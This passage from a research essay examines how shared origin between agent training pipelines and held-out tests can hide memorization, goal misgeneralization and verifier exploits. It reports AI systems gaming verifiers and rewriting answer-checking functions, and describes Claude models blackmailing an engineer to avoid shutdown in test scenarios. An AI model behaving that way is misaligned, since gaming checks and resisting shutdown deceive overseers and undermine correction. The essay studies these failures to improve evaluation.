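An estimate based on only a few pipelines is still imprecise. Suppose that leaving out each of five pipelines in turn gave same-origin advantages of 30, 25, 20, 10 and 5 points (invented numbers). The average is 18, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5 to 31. That interval is probably too narrow, because the five training sets overlap.

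### Can a classifier tell where an environment came from?

A developer can run a check that takes much less compute than training several agents. The developer takes equal numbers of tasks from the training pipeline and the outside test, trains a small classifier on some of them to predict each task's origin, and scores it on the rest, where guessing would be right half the time. Separate classifiers for the instructions, the container recipes and the tests would show which part reveals the origin.

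Detectors of machine-written text show how such a check works and where it fails. In *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026) examined ten datasets of scientific writing. They trained a simple classifier on 27 surface features, such as sentence length and punctuation, but not on the words themselves. In one dataset of paper abstracts, four formatting features were enough to rate a random machine-written abstract as more likely to be machine-written than a random human-written one 99.6% of the time. This happened because the human abstracts had kept the line breaks of their source files, while the machine-written ones were single blocks of text.

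Such a mark can prevent a model from transferring to other datasets. RoBERTa, trained on the three datasets with this formatting difference, scored between 0.995 and 0.997 on held-out text from the same dataset. On four datasets without the difference it scored 0.333, the score a model gets by always giving the same answer. Making the formatting uniform before training raised the average score on those four to 0.652. DeBERTa never relied on the line breaks because its tokenizer discards them.

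But the classifier's accuracy didn't predict which datasets would transfer badly. Across the ten datasets, its rank correlation with the drop on other datasets was −0.16, which is indistinguishable from zero. Ten datasets are too few to rule out a modest link, but a recognizable origin isn't enough to show that a model will fail elsewhere. Similarity between tasks is also a poor guide to transfer. *CrossEnv* (2026), which trains agents on synthetic tasks that span several environments, groups the tasks in outside benchmarks by their similarity to the training data. The agents improved on the least similar tasks, and greater similarity didn't consistently bring larger gains.

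A classifier may also tell the two origins apart for harmless reasons, such as a difference in topic or file names. If it can't, the two origins may still share a weakness. For example, if both pipelines leave out tasks about training machine-learning models, the classifier can't detect that omission by comparing them.

A better check is to change the mark and see whether the model's behavior changes. Voznyuk and Grabovoy gave machine-written abstracts the line breaks of human ones without changing the words. As a control, they reformatted the same abstracts in the usual machine style. On the three datasets where human and machine abstracts had different line breaks, one public detector's average confidence that a text was machine-written, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.20 to 0.27 more than in the control. For another detector, RADAR, the difference was close to zero, so only the first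 detector relied on the line breaks, though both had access to them.

Developers could adapt this to agent environments by taking held-out tasks from their own pipeline, replacing the field names that the tests expect with unusual ones, and stating the new names in the instruction. As a control, they would make the same change with names in the pipeline's usual style. If the trained agent scored lower with the unusual names than in the control, and the untrained model didn't, the agent would have been relying on the pipeline's habits.

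## Can a shared generator hide a wrongly learned goal?

A shared generator can hide a wrongly learned goal if it never produces an environment in which the intended goal and some easier goal require different behavior. An agent can then learn the easier goal and still pass every held-out test from that generator. Researchers call it goal misgeneralization when an agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal.

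"Goal" here describes behavior. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) count a model as having a goal if its behavior can be viewed as performing the corresponding task well, whether or not the model represents the goal internally or desires it. For a failure to count as goal misgeneralization, the model must also be able to achieve the intended goal in the new setting, or to learn to do so quickly. Otherwise the model failed because it lacked the ability, so a drop on an outside benchmark isn't enough to show that an agent learned a wrong goal.

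### Moving the coin in CoinRun

The best-known example uses CoinRun, the coin-collecting game described earlier. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million timesteps. The coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall, and reaching it earned 10 points and ended the episode.

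The researchers then made test levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles and reached the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin because they had learned to move right.

*CoinRun* (2023), a paper on correcting this failure, reports that in a similar setup the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels. A baseline agent, used to judge how often an agent gets the coin just in passing, got it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the 3.63-point difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

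Cobbe and colleagues could not have found this problem with their held-out levels, because the generator puts the coin on the far right of every level. An agent that seeks the coin and an agent that runs to the right would both earn the near-perfect score the researchers reported.

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents on mixtures in which some levels had a randomly placed coin. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the agents miss it far less often on the test levels, and larger shares helped more. The other 98% of the levels varied in layout, obstacles and enemies, but that variety didn't help the agents tell the coin from the end of the level.

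Running right wasn't the only wrong goal that fitted the training levels. The coin always lay next to a wall, so the agent could also have learned to go to the wall. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and ran straight through every time. But the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates when the agent was touching the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The training levels were therefore compatible with at least three goals, and two parts of the same agent had learned different wrong ones.

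### Why more held-out levels don't help

The argument has four steps.

1. Take two policies, one that pursues the intended goal and one that pursues a proxy goal. Suppose that both earn the same reward in every environment in the generator's support.
2. Reinforcement learning sees only the reward, so it has no reason to prefer the intended goal. Which one the agent learns depends on chance and on what the model finds easier. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to favor proxies that rely on simpler features or that give more frequent feedback.
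3. Held-out environments come from the same support, so both policies earn the same score on them. This is true for ten environments or for all of CoinRun's $2^{32}$ seeds.
4. Outside the support, the two policies can behave differently and earn very different scores.

The argument doesn't show that the agent has learned the proxy. It shows that a same-origin test can't tell anyone whether it has.

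Sometimes the two goals do differ in a small share $e$ of the instances that the generator produces. If a developer draws $n$ held-out instances independently, the chance that none of them separates the goals is

$$(1-e)^n.$$

| Share of instances that separate the goals | Chance of missing all of them, 500 instances | Chance of missing all of them, 3,000 instances |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.007 | under 0.001 |
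| 0.1% | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| 0.01% | 0.95 | 0.74 |

A developer needs about $3/e$ instances, or 3,000 when $e$ is 0.001, to have a 95% chance of including at least one of this kind.

The formula is too optimistic if the separating instances are clustered, for example if they all fall in a few problem families. The chance of missing them then depends on the number of held-out families. If 2% of families separate the goals, a test with 50 families, like RLVE's, has a 36% chance of including none of them.

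A developer can also miss an agent's failures on separating instances that are in the test. With $e = 0.001$, a test of 3,000 instances contains about three. Failing all three lowers the agent's average score by 0.1 points, while the sampling error at a score of 60% is about 0.9 points. The developer would have to know in advance which instances matter and look at them separately, which is easiest if they are built on purpose, as Langosco and colleagues did.

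### How many separating levels does training need?

A small share of levels that separate the proxy goal from the true goal may not be enough to correct the agent during training. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, built three maze games with two level generators each. One generator made levels in which the two goals mostly agree, and the other made levels in which they mostly differ. In one game, a mouse looks for cheese that usually lies in the top-left corner, so "go to the corner" is a good proxy for "go to the cheese". The researchers mixed the two kinds of level in different proportions and generated new levels throughout training so the agents couldn't memorize a fixed set.

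In two of the games, agents pursued the proxy until it differed from the true goal in about 10% of the training levels. In the third, 1% was enough. The 2% that worked in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold, and it was the smallest nonzero share Langosco and colleagues had tried.

Separating levels may be too rare to correct the agent. Suppose each level gives a reward between 0 and 1, and pursuing the proxy reduces reward only in the separating levels. If those make up 1% of training, an agent that always pursues the proxy loses at most 0.01 in average reward. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average can therefore end with that agent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that this outcome is possible, and they observe it in their experiments.

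They also tested methods that favor levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score, instead of sampling levels at random. An agent that ignores the cheese does badly when the cheese isn't in the corner, so these methods select such levels more often. In the corner game, all of them prevented the failure when 1% of the levels separated the goals. But a method that only replays levels from the generator can't select levels the generator never makes. When none of the generator's levels separated the goals, agents learned the true goal only with a method that edits levels, and only when the edits could move the levels outside the original set.

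### The same gap in language-model tasks

Language models can still learn a proxy, though they should be less likely to than game agents because they start with far more prior knowledge and usually receive the goal in an instruction. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, ten example dialogues in which it evaluated expressions such as $j + o - 6$ by first asking the user for the unknown values. Every example had exactly two unknowns. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but when there were none, it asked redundant questions, such as "What's 6?", before giving the answer.

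Gopher was prompted with examples rather than trained with reinforcement learning, but the examples had the same flaw as the CoinRun levels. In all of them, the rules "ask the user something, then answer" and "ask only for what is missing" led to the same behavior. A test with three unknowns lies outside the range of the examples, but Gopher would have passed it. Showing that Gopher followed the first rule required a test with no unknowns.

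Some terminal pipelines have a similar gap by design. Endless Terminals and SETA both discard any task whose tests pass before the agent has done anything. This sensible check also removes every task in which the right outcome is to leave the system unchanged. The goals "change something" and "do what the situation requires" therefore lead to the same action more often in these pipelines than in real work, and the held-out tasks have passed the same check. Nobody appears to have tested whether agents trained on these tasks make unnecessary changes. One hint that they might is that an Agent World Model agent, as described earlier, became worse at recognizing when no tool fits.

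### When the verifier rewards the wrong thing

In CoinRun, the reward was correct, since the agent earned points if and only if it got the coin. A weak verifier is a different problem, because the reward itself is wrong. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses "goal misspecification" for a wrong objective, distinguishes it from goal misgeneralization, and notes that both can occur at once.

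An agent that always runs to the right scores badly as soon as someone moves the coin, but an agent that exploits a weak verifier keeps scoring well on new tasks as long as the verifier scoring them has the same weakness. If every environment in a pipeline has the weakness, the missed-case calculation doesn't apply, because the shortcut and the intended behavior differ everywhere, but the score doesn't record the difference. The developer could find the problem with a stricter check on the existing held-out tasks, without adding rarer ones.

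*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes an experiment with this structure. A language model has to replace each digit in a string according to a table of rules. The verifier checks only the last part of the answer, so a shortcut earns the same reward as a correct answer. The researchers used 608 tasks for training and 208 for testing, with no combination of rule table and input appearing in both. The verifier would accept the same shortcut in both sets, even though the split is clean by the usual standard. The researchers can tell gains in reward from gains in correctness only because they also check every answer in full.

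The problem has also come up by accident. The developers of *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for agents, used their verifier as the reward in reinforcement learning. On search tasks, where only one action should change anything, the agent learned to put increasingly complex code into its tool calls. This code overwhelmed the language model that judged the answers, which then passed answers it should have failed. The developers fixed this by adding a style check to every task. On held-out search tasks scored by the original verifier, the trick would probably have looked like progress. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) reports a less visible version in reasoning tasks, where models produce answers that the verifier accepts without doing the reasoning that the task was meant to require.

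Some evidence suggests that shortcuts learned from one verifier spread to other settings. If they didn't, they would waste training but do little harm elsewhere. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, related models that differ in their reinforcement learning, and finds that R1-Zero exploited the scoring substantially more often on identical tasks. The paper also cites an earlier study in which training on harmless exploits led models to find new ones. A test from outside the pipeline could therefore reveal a shortcut that the pipeline's own verifier rewards, if it checks for that shortcut.

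Changing the test can also hide a shortcut. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a model must reach a target number by arithmetic, and it can cheat by rewriting the function that checks the answer. In one set of training runs, the prompt described this loophole, and two Qwen models exploited it almost every time. When the researchers removed that text from the prompt at test time, the cheating almost disappeared. A developer who tested only with the changed prompt would have missed almost all of the cheating seen in training.

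### Alignment training tested on scenarios like its own

Developers also train models to behave safely and honestly, then test them on scenarios they haven't seen. The most detailed recent account is Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). It describes an attempt to stop Claude models from blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down, which they sometimes did when acting through tools in fictional dilemmas.

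They think a gap in the training data was largely responsible. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, nearly all of its harmlessness training consisted of chats without tool calls. Held-out chats from the same mix would have had no tool calls either, so a good score on them couldn't have revealed the problem. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment with a similar result, in which standard training made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks.

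The Anthropic researchers first tried training on near copies of the test. Claude wrote tens of thousands of scenarios with a similar structure, each with a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. The test measured how often the model misbehaved in scenarios where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Training data | Misalignment rate on the test |
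|---|---|
| None of these scenarios | 22% |
| About 30 million tokens of similar scenarios, with responses that avoid the bait | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with responses that also explain the ethical reasons | about 3% |
| The same approach, with about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to users who face a dilemma | about as low as with 85 million tokens |

Training on scenarios similar to the test nearly eliminated the bad behavior on the test, but it did not reduce misalignment in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues call this training risky because it makes the test worse at detecting misalignment without removing much of it. The advice data looked quite different from the test, since the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice. Training on the advice data worked as well on the test with 1/28 as much data, and it worked better on an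 older version of the audits.

Shared origin can't explain this difference by itself, because Claude wrote both sets of training data and Anthropic built the tests. The two sets differed in how closely their scenarios resembled the test. Response quality also mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped the last step in making the advice data, in which Claude rewrote each response to fit the principles Anthropic wrote for it, the misalignment rate rose to 19%. The result is still a reason for caution about same-origin tests, which are about as close to the training data as a test can be. Kutasov and colleagues add that their audits cover a limited set of failures, so even the better result doesn't show that the model is safe in general.

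Tuning on tests from several sources seems to help. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents searched for training methods that reduce ten kinds of failure, such as deception and giving in to jailbreaks. For each failure, the agents tried to raise scores on three to five benchmarks from different sources. The combined score was a geometric mean, which falls to zero if any one benchmark fails to improve. On a further benchmark that the agents never saw, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten failures.

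When the agents tuned on only one benchmark, the results did not generalize. This fits the view that one source leaves room for proxies that several sources rule out. But using several benchmarks also adds variety in topic and format, so the comparison doesn't show that having different sources caused the improvement. Chen and colleagues used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods, then ran open-ended audits that had played no part in the choice. The chosen methods beat the untrained model in almost every comparison.

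Safe behavior may also transfer badly for reasons unrelated to origin. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, trained a Llama model to imitate either a safe or an unsafe teacher on customer-management tasks from one benchmark. The model learned both equally well on the training tasks, but on new tasks it imitated the safe teacher less accurately. They propose that the safe way to do a task changes more sharply from one task to the next than the plain way does, so it is harder to learn from a limited set. The tasks had the same origin for both teachers, so shared origin can't explain the difference. A fall in safety on an outside test therefore doesn't by itself show that the model learned the pipeline's quirks.

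No published study appears to isolate how a shared origin between training and held-out environments affects the goal that a language-model agent learns, or the results of alignment training. *ATBench* (2026) addresses part of the question. It trained a model on synthetic records to judge the safety of agents, and the model also improved on a benchmark of real records. This is evidence that the model learned more than features specific to the synthetic data, but the result may not apply to agents because the model was trained to judge them, not to act as one.

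*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) changes only the evaluator, the part of the origin that decides what the model is rewarded for. Some agents trained on data scored by GPT-5 mini and others on data scored by Qwen 3 32B. The evaluator each agent had not trained with then scored its work on 72 held-out tasks, so an agent couldn't do well just by learning one evaluator's quirks. This is half of the crossed design described in the previous section. Scoring every agent with its own evaluator as well would have shown how many points agents gained from learning those quirks.

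## Which held-out test supports which claim?

A held-out test from the training pipeline can't reveal problems that the pipeline builds into every task. Outside benchmarks, though, are usually small, often too hard for the model in training, and sometimes more closely related to the training data than they appear.

### The case for same-origin tests

A same-origin test is the clearest way to detect memorization. CoinRun agents scored much lower on new levels than on their training levels, and memorization was the only good explanation because the rules, controls and typical difficulty hadn't changed. A low score on an outside benchmark is harder to explain because any of these may differ.

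Same-origin tests can also be large, because generated tasks are cheap. *Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes RST, a pipeline in which a language model extends 639 existing terminal tasks into longer and harder ones over 15 rounds. The pipeline produced 37,484 tasks at about five cents each, far less than human-written tasks cost.

The tasks aren't independent, because they all descend from 363 of the original seeds. If the scores of tasks from the same seed had a correlation of 0.2, the whole set would be equivalent to about 1,750 independent tasks by the design-effect formula from earlier, which is still about 20 times the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. But in round 15, only 18% of the median task's solution was new compared with its parent, so a random split would test the agent on close relatives of its training tasks. To avoid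 this, a developer would have to hold out every descendant of certain seeds.

A generator also lets the developer match difficulty to the model by choosing rounds where the model solves some tasks and fails others. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, given four attempts per task, solved 90% of the sampled tasks from RST's first round, 20% from the sixth and 2.5% from the fifteenth.

*CLI-Universe* (Hua, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compares three untrained Qwen3 models on Terminal-Bench 2.0, an outside benchmark. The models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters scored 2.5%, 4.0% and 3.4%. The paper concludes that making a model larger doesn't by itself give it terminal ability. But these scores amount to two to four tasks out of 89, so the benchmark may be too hard to show a difference between the models.

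A same-origin test is enough when the agent will only face tasks that the origin could have produced. Suppose a company trains an agent on a copy of its own order desk, using past customer requests. A held-out sample of those requests will probably predict the agent's performance there better than any public benchmark.

The mix of tasks may differ between the test and the job, but the developer can correct for that:

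$$J_T = \sum_k T_k J_k,$$

where $T_k$ is the share of category $k$ in the agent's real work and $J_k$ is its score on that category in the test. For example, suppose the agent scores 0.7 on refunds and 0.4 on complaints. If 80% of the test tasks are refunds, it scores 0.64 overall. If the real work is half refunds and half complaints, the corrected score is 0.55. The correction works only if the test covers every category, the tasks within a category are alike on both sides, and the verifier checks what the company cares about.

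### How broad would a generator have to be?

If a generator were broad enough to cover nearly everything an agent will meet, a same-origin test could also support general claims. Counting the topics in the generated set isn't enough to show that a generator is this broad. Li, Shi and colleagues sort their tasks into 19 domains and report that variety held up, with the effective number of domains falling only from 11.2 to 11.1. But machine learning made up just 0.3% of the seeds, or about two tasks, and no task in rounds 5, 10 or 15 descends from them. Terminal-Bench 2.0, by contrast, has seven tasks on machine learning and model training.

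A better check would collect tasks from people who have never seen the generator and count how many closely resemble tasks it produces. The developer could then train agents on increasingly broad versions of the generator and run the crossed design at each stage. If breadth solves the problem, the same-origin advantage should shrink towards zero on tests from several origins.

XLand's agent did well on hand-written tasks, and Agent World Model's scores on outside tests rose as its training set grew. These results are only part of the evidence needed, because neither study measured whether the advantage on held-out environments with the same origin as the training environments shrank.

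### How independent are the outside benchmarks?

Terminal-Bench 2.0 is the most common outside test for terminal agents. Pi, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities*, describe its 89 tasks as hand-crafted and human-verified. Their pipeline, Terminal-Task-Gen, has some connection to the benchmark, as do RST, CLI-Universe and Meta-Task. All four projects fine-tune models on records of attempts at tasks, and RST also uses reinforcement learning.

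Format is the most visible connection between the training tasks and Terminal-Bench. In *Meta-Task*, an agent writes each new task as a Terminal-Bench package, with the same files for the instruction, container, solution and tests. The agent sees one of 100 example tasks, which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote and people checked, and is instructed in its prompt not to copy the example's content. Meta-Task, RST and Terminal-Task-Gen also collect their training records in Terminus 2, which is the program that runs their models on Terminal-Bench.

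Some of the gain on Terminal-Bench may therefore come from learning this interface. Pi and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B only on mathematics problems, and the model wrote its answers to a file through Terminus 2. Its Terminal-Bench score rose from 2.5% to 5.4%, with a margin of error of nearly 2 points. If the rise is real, practice with the interface is a likely explanation, because the mathematics probably didn't teach the model much about terminals.

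The topic lists overlap too. Terminal-Task-Gen generates synthetic tasks in nine domains, eight of which have the same names as Terminal-Bench categories. CLI-Universe has 17 domains, which include all 15 of Terminal-Bench's named categories, even unusual ones such as "Personal Assistant". According to its appendix, the lists come from patterns in "TB-Agent tasks", which probably means Terminal-Bench.

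This overlap doesn't seem to explain the gains. Pi and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model gained 24 points on the 59 benchmark tasks whose category names match a domain in the pipeline and 25 points on the other 30, calculated from the scores by category. CLI-Universe's largest model didn't improve on games or video processing, although both are on its list. That model also gained 11.3 points on BFCL version 4 and 11.6 on VitaBench, a tool-use benchmark, so it learned more than how to do Terminal-Bench tasks.

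RST's connections are in the other two of its three outside tests. The 100 tasks in Terminal-Bench Hard come from Tmax, the pipeline described earlier, despite the test's name. Li, Shi and colleagues disclose this and call the tasks independently constructed. The pipeline is independent, but a language model wrote the tasks. The third test, Long-Horizon Terminal Bench, has 13 authors, nine of whom also wrote the RST paper. After reinforcement learning, Qwen3.5-27B gained 8.2 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0, 9.3 on Terminal-Bench Hard and 4.0 on Long-Horizon Terminal Bench, so the test with shared authors didn't show an unusually large gain.

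One comparison in the same paper comes close to testing whether shared origin gives an advantage. Li, Shi and colleagues fine-tuned separate copies of Qwen3.5-27B on six datasets, using the same amount of training text for each and removing overlaps with the tests. The copy trained on Tmax records gained only 1.0 point on Terminal-Bench Hard, although the records and the test both came from the Tmax project. Copies trained on two other public datasets gained 1.0 and 1.7 points, and the copy trained on RST gained 5.0. Shared origin gave no visible advantage, but the Tmax records barely improved the model on any test, so there was little improvement for shared origin to increase.

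The table summarizes where each pipeline's material came from and how its makers checked for overlap.

| Pipeline | Starting material | Connection to its outside tests | Overlap check |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Meta-Task* | 39 topic templates, about 2,000 finer topics, 100 example tasks by Claude Opus 4.6 | Terminal-Bench's task format | Compared every instruction with Terminal-Bench's by short word runs, word frequencies and technical terms, and rated no pair high risk |
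| Terminal-Task-Gen, by Pi and colleagues | Existing datasets of mathematics, programming and bug-fixing problems, plus synthetic tasks | Task format and eight topic names | Removed prompts that shared a run of 14 words with a Terminal-Bench 2.0 task |
| *CLI-Universe* | Lists of domains and skills, plus public code and documentation | Lists probably drawn from Terminal-Bench | None in the account of its filters |
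| RST, by Li, Shi and colleagues | 639 tasks from TerminalWorld, a set built from records of real terminal sessions | One test from Tmax, one with shared authors | Compared samples from four rounds with all three tests and found no shared run of 13 tokens |

These checks are good at finding copied text, the most serious problem, but they compare only instructions, not tests or solutions. RST's results show that wording can be similar without copying. In all four samples, the vocabulary of its tasks was closer to Terminal-Bench Hard than to the other two benchmarks. This may be because both sets come from language models, but similar topics could also explain it.

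### Small benchmarks and repeated tuning

Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks, which is enough to detect large gains but too few to give much information about individual skills. Pi and colleagues report that their largest model rose from 0 to 60% in data querying and from 0 to 50% in model training, and call this "a profound leap in functional utility", but the benchmark has only one data-querying task and four model-training tasks.

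Developers also tune against the benchmark. Pi and colleagues used Terminal-Bench 2.0 to compare data sources, filters, context lengths and training orders, and published scores for 18 versions of their 8-billion-parameter model. If all 18 were equally good and each score had an independent error of 2 points, the highest score would be about 3.6 points too high on average.

That can't explain the model's rise from 2.5% to 13.0%, but it is about as large as the differences between competing pipelines. Among models based on Qwen3-32B, CLI-Universe reports 33.4%, Meta-Task 31.8% and SkillSynth 29.6%. These rankings are therefore weak evidence that one pipeline is better than another.

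CLI-Universe also used Terminal-Bench to check part of its pipeline. Hua and colleagues ran their test-writing step on the benchmark's 89 tasks, and the official solutions passed the new tests for 91% of the sampled tasks. This is a sensible way to check verifiers against human work, but if a team adjusts its test writer until it agrees with the benchmark, the benchmark is no longer fully independent of the pipeline. Chen and colleagues avoid some of this problem by keeping one benchmark hidden during tuning.

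### The same model on both sides

Separate teams can use the same model to write tasks or examples. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote SETA's tasks and also the 100 examples that guide Meta-Task. An agent trained on SETA and tested on Meta-Task's output would see tasks from a new team and pipeline, but the examples guiding those tasks would come from the model that wrote its training tasks.

Human authorship doesn't rule out a shared generator. Someone who writes a benchmark task can ask a chatbot to draft the tests, and a label such as "hand-crafted" may not reveal it. It is unclear how often this happens or whether it affects scores. A developer can reduce the risk by asking a benchmark's makers which models they used, or by choosing tasks that people wrote before capable language models existed.

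### Four levels and the claims they support

The table matches the four levels of holding out to the claims that a good score can support.

| Test set | What a good score supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| New instances of a trained family | The agent didn't just memorize its training tasks, and should do well on more tasks of this kind | Whether it can handle any other kind of task |
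| New families from the same pipeline | The skill isn't tied to one template | Whether it depends on the pipeline's prompts, writing model or verifiers |
| Environments from another pipeline | The skill doesn't depend on habits that only the training pipeline has | Whether it depends on habits that both pipelines share |
| Environments by unconnected people | The skill is useful on tasks as other people define them | Whether it covers work that the benchmark leaves out |

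No level replaces the ones above it. If an agent fails on a benchmark by unconnected people, the developer needs the same-origin score to find out why. Flat scores on both tests suggest that the training didn't work. If only the same-origin score rose, the agent may have learned patterns specific to the pipeline, or the benchmark may be too hard to show what it learned. None of the four terminal papers includes a held-out score from its own pipeline in its main results, so readers can't make this comparison.

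None of the four levels is enough by itself to show that an agent learned the intended goal. Showing that requires tasks built to separate the goal from its proxies, like the CoinRun levels with a moved coin. These tasks can have any origin.

### What a paper should disclose

Readers could judge a claim about generalization much more easily if papers gave the following information:

- Who wrote the training and test sets, and which people worked on both. In RST's case, readers have to compare two author lists to find the overlap.
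- Which models wrote, repaired, solved and judged the tasks, with the prompts. Meta-Task and Terminal-Task-Gen both print their prompts.
- Which seed tasks or documents the pipeline started from, how many of them remain in the final set, and whether any test uses the same sources.
- What each filter removed. Hua and colleagues report that only 33.6% of CLI-Universe's candidates survived. For a solver filter, the paper should also name the solver and the number of attempts.
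- The level of the split, and the number of separate families, seeds or authors in the test. "50 families with 50 problems each" is more informative than "2,500 held-out problems".
- What the overlap check compared, including whether it covered tests and solutions as well as instructions.
- Scores before and after training on a same-origin test and at least one separate-origin test, with standard errors that account for related tasks.
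- How many settings the team compared on the separate-origin test before choosing one.

Most of this costs nothing because the team already has the information. The same-origin score requires holding some tasks out of training, but for a pipeline like RST, generating 500 extra tasks would cost about $25.
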